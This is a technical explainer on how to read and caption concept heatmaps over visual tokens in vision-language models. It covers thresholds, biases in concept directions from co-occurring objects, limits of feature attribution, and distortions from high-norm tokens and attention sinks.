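Dark red is more informative than pale red, but it still has to be compared with scores from images without the concept. Goldberg and colleagues used the 98th percentile of those scores as a cut-off, so 2% of the tokens in those images score above it. In OpenSurfaces, a dataset of labelled surface materials, the average share of tokens on the concept that scored above the cut-off rose through the early layers and levelled off in the middle ones, with a peak of about 0.4. So even at the best layer, most patches of wood or fabric scored no higher than some patches in images without the material.

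The chance that a patch scoring above the cut-off shows the concept also depends on how common the concept is. Suppose the concept covers 500 of 10,000 patches, and the other 9,500 pass the cut-off as often as patches in images without it. About 200 of the 500 will pass, along with about 190 of the 9,500, so about half of the passing patches show the concept. If the concept covers 100 patches instead, the share falls to about one in six.

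Goldberg and colleagues also report that most images with a concept contain at least one token above the 98th percentile. This is weak evidence on its own, because images without the concept would average about 12 such tokens each (2% of a 576-token grid), although these may be concentrated in a few images.

A higher threshold works better. Goldberg and colleagues tested a rule that predicts a concept is present if the image's highest-scoring token exceeds a threshold, which they chose for each concept using separate validation images. They call tokens above the threshold SuperActivators. In the photograph of the dog in the car mirror, only the maps for concepts that were present had tokens above the threshold, so the rule would not have predicted a person.

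The next table compares this rule with other ways of deciding whether an image contains a concept. The model is Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, and the directions come from linear classifiers. The measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of images containing the concept that the method identifies). A perfect score is 1.

| Basis for the decision | COCO | OpenSurfaces | Pascal |
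|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Last token | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Average over tokens | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Class token | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Asking the model | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Highest-scoring token | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.82 |

The highest-scoring token leads the average by a large margin in COCO and Pascal, which consist mainly of everyday objects and their parts, but by only 0.06 for the materials in OpenSurfaces. The comparison with asking the model is also somewhat uneven, because the methods that use directions had labelled images for choosing a layer and a threshold for each concept, while the model just answered yes or no.

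The advantage also appears in most other tests. Across three image datasets and three text datasets, using the highest-scoring token gave the best average in 47 of 48 combinations of dataset, model and type of direction. The clearest exception was a set of partly synthetic posts labelled for sarcasm, where it did best in only one of eight combinations.

F1 usually peaked when just 5 to 10% of the tokens on a concept passed the threshold. Lower thresholds included more of these tokens but let in too many false positives. A map that marks only that 5 to 10% can therefore be a good guide to whether a picture contains a car and still leave most of the car unmarked. Sparse autoencoder features, however, gave similar results over a range of thresholds, possibly because their training already suppresses weak responses.

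### Why a few tokens pull away from the rest

Goldberg and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for these few high scores. They consider an attention head that compares tokens by their concept scores and also copies the concept from one token to another. In the simplest version, token i's score changes from sᵢ to

sᵢ′ = sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ, where αᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(γ sᵢ sⱼ).

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight that token i gives to token j. The positive numbers γ and λ set how strongly the scores influence attention and how much the head adds. A token with a high score gives more weight to other tokens with high scores, so it takes in a higher average and rises further. The theorem states that a gap Δ between two tokens' scores becomes

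Δ′ = (1 + λγV) Δ.

V is the attention-weighted variance of the scores, averaged over the range between the two tokens. It is positive unless all scores are equal, so every gap grows.

A second theorem shows that gaps between scores grow by a larger factor near the top if the attention-weighted scores have a longer tail above their average than below it. In an example with ten tokens, γ = 0.1 and λ = 1, eight tokens have a score of 0, one has 1 and one has 4. A token at 0 gives all ten tokens equal weight and gains their average, 0.5. The token at 1 gains 0.67 and the token at 4 gains 1.47. The new scores are 0.5, 1.67 and 5.47, so the lower gap has grown by 17% and the upper gap by 27%. The eight tokens at 0 have also changed from neutral to pale red, solely because the average they gained includes the other two tokens' scores.

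If the head acts many times, attention concentrates on the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. The scores of all tokens on the same side of zero then change by nearly the same amount, and the ratios between them approach 1. Goldberg and colleagues argue that real models have too few layers to reach this stage. A token far enough below zero attends mostly to the lowest-scoring token, which lowers its own score further, so attention can deepen a blue region as well as a red one.

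Goldberg and colleagues found attention heads of roughly this kind in every trained model they examined, with at least one for each concept and typically about six. They then removed heads one after another, starting with those that best fitted the description, and measured the gap between the top 5% of tokens and those in the middle. In 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, the gap shrank more than when they removed heads in random order.

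The theory shows how an existing upper tail grows, but not where the tail comes from. When the analysis allows for interference from the rest of the model, only gaps that are already large compared with the overall spread are certain to grow. The equations also use only the scores, so a token that starts with a high score by mistake will rise just as fast as one that shows the concept. The theorem therefore cannot show that the highest-scoring tokens are reliable. The evidence for that comes from the detection results.

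### Reading the emotion overlays

The emotion maps of Xing and colleagues use a different kind of threshold, the top 30% of tokens in each image, and a separate colour scale for each image. The highlighted region is therefore the same size in every image, even one of a neutral face, and the scores determine only its location.

The choice of images also favours clear results. For each emotion, Xing and colleagues ranked 3,999 photographs by the cosine similarity of their averaged hidden states to the emotion direction, then sampled three from those in the top 50 whose labels matched the emotion. For disgust in Qwen3-VL, 40 of the top 50 showed disgusted faces. The collection contains roughly 500 such faces, so the examples come from the highest-scoring 8% or so. The model's directions correctly identified only 34% of the disgusted faces when used to sort all the faces into six emotions. The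 overlays show what the disgust direction picks out in the highest-scoring faces, and maps of the other disgusted faces could look quite different.

In these examples, the highlighted locations are plausible. The highlights often cover the nose and mouth for disgust, and the eyes and brow for sadness. For both fear and surprise, they tend to cover the eyes and mouth, so a reader could not tell those two apart from location alone. Hair, clothing and the edges of the image are less strongly highlighted.

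The photographs are close crops of faces, so the highlights have few other places to fall. Xing and colleagues point out that the maps therefore cannot show a preference for faces over ordinary backgrounds. They add that the highlighted areas are broad, and that by a later layer a token may hold information from other parts of the image. They also caution that the maps do not test which regions cause the model's prediction. Their evidence that the directions affect the model's answers comes from separate experiments in which they added the directions to the hidden states.

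### What a caption has to state

A reader can interpret a concept map only if the caption gives the layer, measure, baseline, colour scale, threshold and method used to choose the images. The colour scale should include its limits, preferably as numbers on a colour bar. A percentage threshold needs a reference group, because "top 5%" could refer to the tokens in this image, all tokens that lie on the concept, or tokens from images without it, and these can give very different cut-offs. The researcher should also state whether the images were picked at random or from those with the highest scores, and whether any of them lack the concept.

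For the anger overlays, a sufficient caption would be:

> The colours show each token's cosine similarity to the anger direction at layer 24 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B, with no mean subtracted from the hidden states. The top 30% of tokens in each image are highlighted, and the colours are scaled separately for each image. The three faces are a random sample of those labelled "anger" among the 50 highest-ranked of 3,999 photographs.

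## Theory: why a high score can arise without the concept

A patch can score high for a concept it does not show, even when all the labels and calculations are correct. The linear model behind concept directions, in which each hidden state is a sum of vectors, is enough to demonstrate this.

### Objects that accompany the concept

Suppose a researcher computes a "boat" direction as a difference of means, using photographs with one label for the whole image. Water appears in 90% of the photographs with boats and in 10% of the others. Let boat and water stand for the vectors that these things add to a hidden state, and c for everything the two groups share. The means are then

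m₁ = c + boat + 0.9 water

m₀ = c + 0.1 water,

and the direction is m₁ − m₀ = boat + 0.8 water.

Assume the boat and water vectors have length one and are perpendicular, and that the researcher subtracts c before scoring. A patch with only a boat scores boat · (boat + 0.8 water) = 1, and a patch with only water scores 0.8. Scaling the direction to length one changes both scores by the same factor, so a patch of empty sea still gets 80% of the boat patch's score.

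The problem can be worse under other assumptions. If the boat and water vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the scores are 1.4 and 1.3, so water gets 93% of the boat's score. Object size also matters if the researcher averages over all the tokens of an image, as Xing and colleagues did with faces. Suppose a boat covers 10% of the patches in its photograph, and water covers 40% wherever it appears. The difference of means becomes 0.1 boat + 0.32 water, and a patch of water scores 3.2 times as high as a patch of boat. Raising the threshold would then remove the boat from the map before it removed the water.

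Some datasets are even more lopsided. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of the landbirds but only 4% of the waterbirds have land behind them. If the other backgrounds are all water, a "landbird" direction computed against the waterbirds includes 0.91 (land − water). Under the same assumptions as before, a patch of grass would score 91% as high as the bird, and a patch of lake would turn blue.

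Nicolson and colleagues formally define such cases and test the definition on synthetic images. A concept vector is entangled with a second concept if every hidden state with the second concept scores higher along the vector than every hidden state without that concept. The "boat" direction above is entangled with water in this sense among photographs without boats.

The usual remedy is to balance the examples. If half of the boat photographs and half of the others contain water, the water term is (0.5 − 0.5) water = 0. But the full formula has a term for everything that is more common in one group than in the other:

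m₁ − m₀ = boat + Σ (pₖ − qₖ) objectₖ,

where pₖ and qₖ are the shares of photographs with and without boats that contain object k. Balancing for water does nothing about docks or ropes. It can even add a new term. If the researcher finds the extra water by adding beach scenes without boats, sand may become more common among the counterexamples, and patches of sand will turn blue.

Wu and colleagues automate part of the search when training image classifiers. They start with a bank of named concepts and look for those whose link to a class varies between subsets of the training data. If beds appear mostly with cats, their method mixes pictures of beds into the dog photographs. The method balances only concepts in the bank. It also needs some pictures of cats without beds. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the data could separate the two if they always appeared together.

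Labelling individual patches is more direct, because patches of water then count as counterexamples to "boat". But patch labels do not remove information about water that attention has already carried into the boat's own patches.

A linear classifier can also reduce the water term without anyone naming water. One classic version, the Fisher discriminant, uses the direction r = Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀), where Σ is the covariance of the hidden states within each group. It gives less weight to anything that varies a lot within a group. Whether a boat photograph contains water has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the same holds for the other photographs. If both the boat and water components also have independent noise of variance σ², the weight on water relative to boat is

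0.8 σ² / (0.09 + σ²).

With σ² = 0.01, a patch of water scores only 8% as high as a boat. With σ² = 1, it scores 73% as high, which is not much better than with the difference of means.

### Reading directions and writing directions

Classifiers have a different weakness, which is that they may give weight to parts of the hidden state that contain nothing about the concept. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, described this problem in brain recordings, where researchers often took a large classifier weight as a sign that a brain region was involved in a task. In their simplest example, there are two measurements,

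x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d,

where s is the signal and d is noise that affects both. Subtracting the second from the first leaves exactly s, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). It gives x₂ as much weight as x₁, although x₂ contains no signal. But when the signal increases by 1, the measurements change by (1, 0).

The vector (1, −1) is a reading direction, because a dot product with it recovers the amount of signal. When the signal changes, the measurements move along the vector (1, 0), which is the writing direction. Haufe and colleagues call the reading direction a filter and the writing direction an activation pattern.

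For a concept map, let x₁ and x₂ be two numbers in a patch's hidden state. Let s be 1 if the patch shows a boat and 0 otherwise, and let d be the brightness of the light relative to the average. The table shows the scores of four patches along each direction.

| Patch | (x₁, x₂) | Score along (1, −1) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat in average light | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Boat in shadow | (0, −1) | 1 | 0 |
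| Glare, no boat | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar object that lowers only x₂ | (0, −1) | 1 | 0 |

The writing direction wrongly turns the glare red and fails to turn the boat in shadow red. The reading direction gets both right, but it wrongly turns the unfamiliar object red, because that patch has the same hidden state as a boat in shadow. Reading along (1, −1) works only if the noise affects both numbers equally. That may be true of averages over whole photographs, or of one dataset, but not of single patches in new images.

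In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the uninformative measurement gets the larger weight. The averages of the two classes are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only x₁ differs on average between them, but the noise in x₁ and x₂ is negatively correlated. The best weights are proportional to (1, 2) and raise the correlation with the class from 0.83 for x₁ alone to 0.92. On a map made with these weights, something that raises only x₂ would look twice as red as something that raises only x₁ by the same amount.

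Haufe and colleagues prove that a reading direction r can be converted into a writing direction a with

a = Cov(x, r · x) / Var(r · x),

which measures how much each number in x changes along with the score. In both of their examples, this gives a direction of (1, 0). For r and a to agree in general, the numbers in x have to be uncorrelated and equally variable, which is unlikely for the hidden states of a trained model.

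A direction that reads a concept better can work less well for steering, in which researchers add a direction to a hidden state. Adding (1, 0) raises s by 1 and leaves d unchanged. Adding (1, −1) raises s by 2 but also lowers d by 1, so the new hidden state represents more boat in darker light. If a later layer detects boats from x₁ alone, a push along (1, −1) has only 71% of the effect of an equally long push along (1, 0). But a later layer that computes x₁ − x₂ would respond more strongly to (1, −1), so which direction steers a given model best depends on what its later layers compute.

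Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this in three language models. They built a series of directions,

(Σ + λI)⁻¹ (m₁ − m₀),

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction adjusted for the noise, as in the Fisher discriminant, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. They compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. The best readers ranked a random text with the concept above a random text without it 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the difference of means. For truthfulness, however, steering along the best reader had only 21 to 64% of the effect of the difference of means.

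The results for sentiment were less clear. The best reader steered about as well as the difference of means. A direction between the two did 27 to 56% better, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for reading and steering. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best reader was.

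Many different directions may also detect a concept well. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found two directions in a language model that each separated fake examples from real ones almost perfectly, yet had a cosine similarity of only 0.11. Their cosine similarities to the direction used for intervention were 0.12 and −0.06. One of the two detection directions was a difference of means, so that method does not guarantee a good steering direction either.

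### Concept vectors that separate the two jobs

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied the distinction to concept activation vectors in image classifiers. They replace the concept classifier's weights with Cov(h, t) / Var(t), where h is the hidden state and t is the concept label, and call the result a pattern-based vector. When the labels are yes or no, this vector has the same direction as the difference between the mean hidden states with and without the concept.

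To test which method was more accurate, Pahde and colleagues inserted timestamps into photographs of skin and brightened X-rays of hands. They found the true writing direction by comparing the hidden states of the same image with and without the change. They also used synthetic birds with interchangeable parts. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and for all three kinds of image, the pattern-based vector was closer to the true direction, while the classifier was better at separating images with the concept from those without it. Pahde and colleagues accept that classifiers may be better for deciding whether a concept is present, which is also the usual purpose of a concept map.

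Pattern-based vectors don't solve the problem with water. They exclude noise only if it is independent of the concept, and water is not independent of boats. Cov(h, t) includes everything that varies with the label, so the pattern-based vector for the photographs above is still boat + 0.8 water. Adding this vector to a hidden state would also add water.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, learn two directions for each concept. In the simplest version of their model, a patch's hidden state is

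h = k a + n d,

where a is the concept's writing direction, d is a distractor, and k and n are the amounts of each. If the reading direction r satisfies r · a = 1 and r · d = 0, then r · h = k, the amount of the concept alone. With water as the distractor, a patch of boat scores 1 and a patch of water scores 0. This works even if the boat and water vectors are not perpendicular, as long as they are not parallel.

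The method has to find the water direction before excluding it. Doumanoglou and colleagues find directions by clustering the hidden states of patches from unlabelled images and learning the pairs of directions together. They then name the directions by comparing their maps with annotated images. Image-level co-occurrence is therefore less of a problem than for a difference of means, but a direction's name again depends on which concepts someone annotated.

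Doumanoglou and colleagues use the pairs to make concept contribution maps, which combine where a concept is with how it affects a class. For a class score that is a dot product with a vector u, the contribution of a patch is essentially

(u · a)(r · h).

The first factor, u · a, is the effect of the concept on the class, and the second is the concept score of the patch. If the class score does not depend on the concept, u · a is 0 and the whole map is blank, however clearly the concept appears in the image. An image classifier has one u for each class. In a model that answers questions in text, the effect of a concept can change with the question, so a single value of u · a would not be enough.

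### A concept can be present without being used

Pahde and colleagues give a small example in which a model ignores a concept completely. The concept moves the hidden state along (1, 1), and the classifier has weights (1, −1):

concept score: (1, 1) · (x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂

class score: (1, −1) · (x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂

Adding t(1, 1) to the hidden state raises the concept score by 2t and leaves the class score unchanged. So a concept map could be accurate in every patch and still show something that doesn't affect the class score.

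A transformer can easily carry information that it doesn't use. Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so information from an early layer can persist even if no later layer uses it. The model may also use the information for some questions and not others. For example, a pneumonia model may not use the hospital marker on an X-ray, but the marker would be essential to a question about where the X-ray came from. Information should therefore be called "unused" only in relation to a particular output.

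Testing whether a model uses a concept can give a false positive if the concept direction is inaccurate. In the example, adding t(1, 0) instead of t(1, 1) raises the class score by t, so the model seems sensitive to the concept. Pahde and colleagues added noise at different angles and found that the classifier-based vector moved away from (1, 1), so the apparent sensitivity depended on the angle of the noise. The apparent sensitivity stayed at 0 with the pattern-based vector.

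More data of the same kind may not help. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that observed hidden states and outputs do not, in general, determine the effect of an intervention. For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every recorded hidden state. A model that outputs x₁ and one that outputs x₂ then produce identical data, so every correlation or classifier computed from the data is the same for both. Yet raising x₁ alone changes only the first model's output. The proof extends this to any intervention that moves hidden states, on average, in a direction along which the recorded states never vary.

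A researcher with access to the model's weights can get around this by computing gradients. Guo and colleagues removed individual sparse autoencoder features from language models and compared the results with predictions from gradients and from linear probes. When removing a feature had an effect, gradients correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for the probes. The probes may have done worse than chance partly because they used only the last token, so they predicted no change for features that were active only at earlier tokens.

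A statistically significant direction may also have no measurable effect. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* describes a 2026 case where ablating such a direction in a small language model did not change the model's behaviour at all.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

An attribution map of a model's answer can highlight a region that the model uses but that does not contain the concept. Suppose x₁ comes from a patch of the boat, whose colours depend on the light, and x₂ comes from a patch of sky that shows only the light. A model that computes x₁ − x₂ uses the sky to correct for the light, and a gradient map gives both patches the same magnitude.

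Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model can predict the disease better by taking age into account. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) treats importance assigned to suppressors as a false positive. That is right if the map is meant to show where the evidence for a boat is. But the sky does affect this model's output, so the map describes the model correctly.

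Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit on what some attribution maps can show about a model's behaviour. Their main theorem applies to methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image.
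- **Linearity:** if the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

Suppose someone uses the attribution of a feature to decide between two hypotheses about what happens when that feature changes slightly, for example that the output rises or that it stays the same. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the rise when it exists, and specificity is the chance of correctly finding no rise. Taking the worst case over all the models that fit each hypothesis, the theorem states that

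specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

A complete method has to account for the model's behaviour at the baseline, which may be far from the actual input. Take two models whose only input is the brightness of a pixel, which is currently 0.5, and a baseline of 0.2. The first model's output is 0.5 at every brightness. The second model's output falls from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.4 at a brightness of 0.4, then rises to 0.5 at the current brightness and 0.6 at a brightness of 0.6. Each model has the same output at the baseline and at the current brightness, so completeness requires an attribution of zero in both. Yet brightening the pixel slightly has no effect in the first model and raises the output in the second.

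The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small range of changes the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Bilodeau and colleagues consider this flexibility typical of neural networks of moderate size.

The result applies to maps made with integrated gradients or SHAP when someone uses them to infer what would happen if part of the input changed. SHAP assigns each feature its average effect when added to different combinations of the other features. The result extends to groups of features, so it also covers attributions for whole patches or visual tokens, such as the integrated-gradient maps that Neo and colleagues made for the answer "Yes". Those maps still correctly divide up the difference from the baseline, but a bright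 token does not guarantee that changing it slightly would change the answer.

The theorem does not cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME, Grad-CAM or attention maps, because their values do not have to add up to the difference from a baseline. It also does not cover linear models, which are not flexible enough to satisfy the second assumption. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently small changes, the gradient does show whether the output is sensitive to a feature.

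The theorem does not cover a concept map either, because the map is not an attribution of the model's output. It is also safe to read a map of dot products as an attribution of the total concept score, because that total is a linear function of the hidden states. Changing a token's state changes the total by exactly the dot product of that change with the concept direction. The theorem would matter only if someone used integrated gradients or SHAP to attribute the concept score to the pixels, because the network between the pixels and the hidden states is not linear.

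Methods outside the theorem can also be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues tested SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME on convolutional networks trained on three standard image datasets. They used each method to predict whether brightening a pixel would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that pixel. All five did about as well as guessing. On tabular data with a few features, the three methods outside the theorem sometimes did much better. The image tests used single pixels, which usually have little effect, so they are weaker evidence about maps of whole objects.

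A worst case over all possible models may be too pessimistic for a trained one. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average for a very simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, and for suitable baselines, any complete and linear method gives an attribution with the wrong sign in more than a quarter but fewer than half of these models.

The alternative they propose is to change the input many times and observe the output. For a single feature, suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ. With n random changes, they describe a test that never reports an effect when there is none and detects a real one with probability

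1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, for example, 22 runs of the model are enough for a 90% chance of detection. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting a 1% change in the output with the same probability would take about 20,000 runs.

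## Measurements of where visual tokens keep information

A visual token's place in the grid identifies only the pixels it started from, and every attention step adds information from other tokens. Even small additions build up quickly. Suppose each of an encoder's 24 layers adds one tenth of the average hidden state to every token, and later layers leave this material unchanged. The total grows by a factor of 1.1 per layer, or nearly tenfold over the encoder, while the token's original contents stay the same size and end up as about a tenth of the total.

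Trained encoders mix less evenly than this. *Beyond Compression* (2026) summarises earlier comparisons in which Vision Transformers brought in information from the whole image in their early layers but also kept local detail. *Geometry without Position?* (2026) describes a test of how distinct the tokens remain, in which a linear layer had to predict one token's vector from that of another token a fixed distance away. In almost all models the predictions got worse with distance, so each token held some information that the layer could not recover from distant tokens. Without the position vectors that encoders normally add at the start, the predictions were about equally good at every distance.

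A single token can hold a lot of information about the whole image. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without labels. They picked one ordinary patch token at random from each image and trained a linear classifier to predict the image's category from it. The classifier identified the correct one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories 65.8% of the time. Some of these patches must have shown the object itself, but many would have shown something else.

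### Long vectors on plain background

Darcet and colleagues also found that about 2% of the tokens in the largest DINOv2 model had vectors roughly ten times as long as those of the other tokens. These high-norm tokens mostly came from plain background patches that closely resembled their neighbours. They separated from the other tokens around layer 15 of 40 and appeared only after a third of the training.

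Linear classifiers recovered less local information from high-norm tokens than from ordinary ones. They predicted an ordinary token's exact grid position 41.7% of the time, with an average error of 0.8 squares, compared with 22.8% and 5.1 squares for high-norm tokens. High-norm tokens also gave worse reconstructions of their patches' pixels. But they were much better for classifying the whole image. On a dataset of car models, accuracy was 85.2% using one high-norm token and 10.8% using one ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses tokens from uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

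They fixed this by training new models with a few extra tokens, called registers, which do not correspond to any patch and give the model dedicated storage. The long vectors disappeared from the image patches, and one register was enough to remove the visible artefacts.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the long vectors to a few neurons. In a 12-layer version of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, the long vectors first appeared after layer 6, and fewer than ten neurons in that layer were consistently very active on them. Jiang and colleagues selected the ten most active neurons from the layers up to that point. When they copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron's activation to zero elsewhere, the long vector moved to that patch. They could also arrange the long vectors in the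 shape of a heart.

The same edit can move the long vectors into an extra token outside the image, which works as a register without retraining. Switching the neurons off instead cut OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%, so the model needs a long vector somewhere.

Jiang and colleagues also showed that a patch loses its own contents when it receives a long vector. CLIP often misclassifies an object that has another object's name written on it, and in their test set this happened 50.5% of the time. The rate fell to 7.5% when they moved the long vectors onto the writing, and to 7.6% when they painted over the writing instead.

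### Which encoders have them

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* that a model's size does not reliably predict how many high-norm tokens it has, although Darcet and colleagues had linked these tokens to large models. The base version of OpenCLIP had at least as many as the much larger "huge" version. The original DINO had none, and neither did the small and base versions of DINOv2. The researchers also found that a patch can dominate an attention map without having a high norm, so an attention map does not reliably identify these tokens.

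The information in high-norm tokens also varies between models. In OpenCLIP's base version, the image's category could be predicted from one high-norm token 69.5% of the time, compared with 59.2% for an ordinary token. In PVT, an encoder whose token grid shrinks in later stages, high-norm tokens were less predictive than ordinary ones, at 63.5% against 69.3%. For DINOv2, *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) associates registers with high-level visual concepts and high-norm patch tokens more with structure and texture.

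Ordinary tokens also keep more position information in some encoders than in others. In the test by Baxevanakis and colleagues, a classifier found the exact position of an ordinary token 45.5% of the time in the largest DINOv2 model, but only 6.8% in OpenCLIP's base version. They attribute the difference to DINOv2's training, which included predicting the contents of hidden patches. OpenCLIP, like CLIP, learned only to match whole images with texts.

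### How a long vector creates a false hot spot

A high-norm token can turn a patch of empty sky red on a "dog" map in two ways. The table uses invented numbers, with ordinary tokens of length 50 and high-norm tokens of length 500.

| Patch | Length | Cosine with "dog" | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 50 | 0.40 | 20 |
| Grass | 50 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| Sky, long vector with unrelated contents | 500 | 0.10 | 50 |
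| Sky, long vector with a summary of the image | 500 | 0.40 | 200 |

The unrelated sky patch has a higher dot product than the dog patch only because its vector is long. Cosine scoring corrects this, as it did for token D in the earlier example. It does not correct the last row, where the sky token does contain information about a dog, so its score is accurate even though the dog is elsewhere in the image.

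Tokens with long vectors also distort the calculations used to make the heatmap. If 12 of 576 tokens are ten times as long as the others and point the same way, they add about a fifth of an ordinary token's length to the image's mean hidden state. Subtracting that mean shifts the scores of all the other patches. High-norm tokens also skew a direction learned from whole-image averages, because each counts about ten times as much as an ordinary token.

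Masking deals with both kinds of false hot spot. The researcher measures the length of every token, leaves the longest ones out of the mean and the colour limits, and colours their squares grey, because a reader would take the neutral colour for a score of zero. The cut-off depends on the model, so it is best to plot the lengths first and look for a gap. Darcet and colleagues used a length of 150 for the largest DINOv2 model, and Jiang and colleagues used 75 for OpenCLIP. In SigLIP, which like CLIP is an encoder trained on image-text pairs, some of the tokens that draw the most attention sit in the same places near the corners of every image, so *Tango* (2026) masks them by position.

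Masking leaves holes in the map, and nothing can recover what the masked patches originally contributed at that layer. Registers avoid the holes but require retraining, and maps from a retrained model are weak evidence about the original. The edit by Jiang and colleagues changes much less, but it still changes the hidden states the map is supposed to describe.

### Whether the language model uses these tokens

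Two studies of LLaVA-1.5-7B seem to conflict on whether high-norm visual tokens matter after the encoder. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that a typical image has three to five of these tokens and that they matter to the language model. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that the language model makes little use of them.

Both describe the tokens as attention sinks, meaning tokens that draw far more attention than their contents seem to justify. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a common explanation in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. They stress that a sink must also contribute little, in addition to drawing high attention.

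Luo and colleagues measured attention from the words of the answer. High-norm tokens each received 1.13% of it, about seven times the 0.153% that each ordinary visual token received. But four high-norm tokens together received only about 4.5%, while the other 570 or so visual tokens received roughly 87%.

The two studies also selected their tokens differently. Luo and colleagues chose tokens with vectors longer than 100, while Fan and colleagues chose those with vectors longer than 75 in the encoder's last layer. LLaVA-1.5 passes on the output of the second-to-last layer, and Luo and colleagues suspect that long vectors stand out less in the last one. The two sets of tokens may therefore differ, which could explain some, but probably not all, of the disagreement about attention.

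The evidence about what high-norm tokens contain is easier to reconcile. Fan and colleagues averaged these tokens within each image and found cosine similarities above 0.99 between different images, which they took as a sign that the tokens are redundant placeholders. Luo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on averaged high-norm tokens from a CLIP encoder and identified the main object among ten categories 86.5% of the time, compared with 51.2% for an average of five ordinary tokens.

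Both results can be true. Suppose each average is a shared vector s plus a perpendicular part e that varies independently between images. If s and e have the same lengths in every image, the cosine similarity between two images is

‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖e‖²).

If the value is 0.99 and the total length is 100, e has a length of 10. A classifier can ignore s, which never changes, and read e. Near-identical vectors can therefore still hold information about the image, so calling them placeholders is an overstatement.

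For a concept map, though, s matters more. The dot product with a concept direction v is s · v + e · v, and the first term is the same in every image. If s · v is large and positive for "dog", the high-norm tokens will be red on every "dog" map, including maps of empty rooms. Cosine scoring does not fix this, because s makes up nearly the whole vector.

In most experiments, removing these tokens had little effect on performance. When Fan and colleagues deleted them before the language model, the average score over twelve benchmarks went from 52.7 to 52.8. Jiang and colleagues moved the long vectors of a related model, LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, into a register that they did not pass to the language model. The average over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and the language model's attention maps became cleaner. Schaumlöffel and colleagues saw almost no change in the answers when they ablated such tokens.

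Luo and colleagues sorted 600 questions by type and got a more mixed result. A model that received only the high-norm tokens did well on general questions about simple images, while removing those tokens helped with questions about details. The researchers then trained models with a separate connector for the high-norm tokens and a way to choose between these and the other tokens. This raised the average score of one small model from 48.6 to 54.3, but that of LLaVA-7B only from 56.6 to 56.8. In LLaVA-1.5, then, the high-norm tokens hold information that the language model can use but rarely needs, so masking them on a concept map hides little that affects the answers.

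### Sinks that form inside the language model

Other visual tokens become sinks only inside the language model. Fan and colleagues found that in the second layer of LLaVA-1.5, these tokens turn sharply towards the vector of the marker that opens the text sequence. From then on, their concept scores reflect that marker more than the image. Luo and colleagues found that these sinks have extreme values in different dimensions from the encoder's high-norm tokens, so a mask based on token norms in the encoder will miss them. *CAPA* (2026) divides visual sinks in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL into those that contribute a lot and those that contribute very little despite the attention they receive, a difference that an attention map cannot show.

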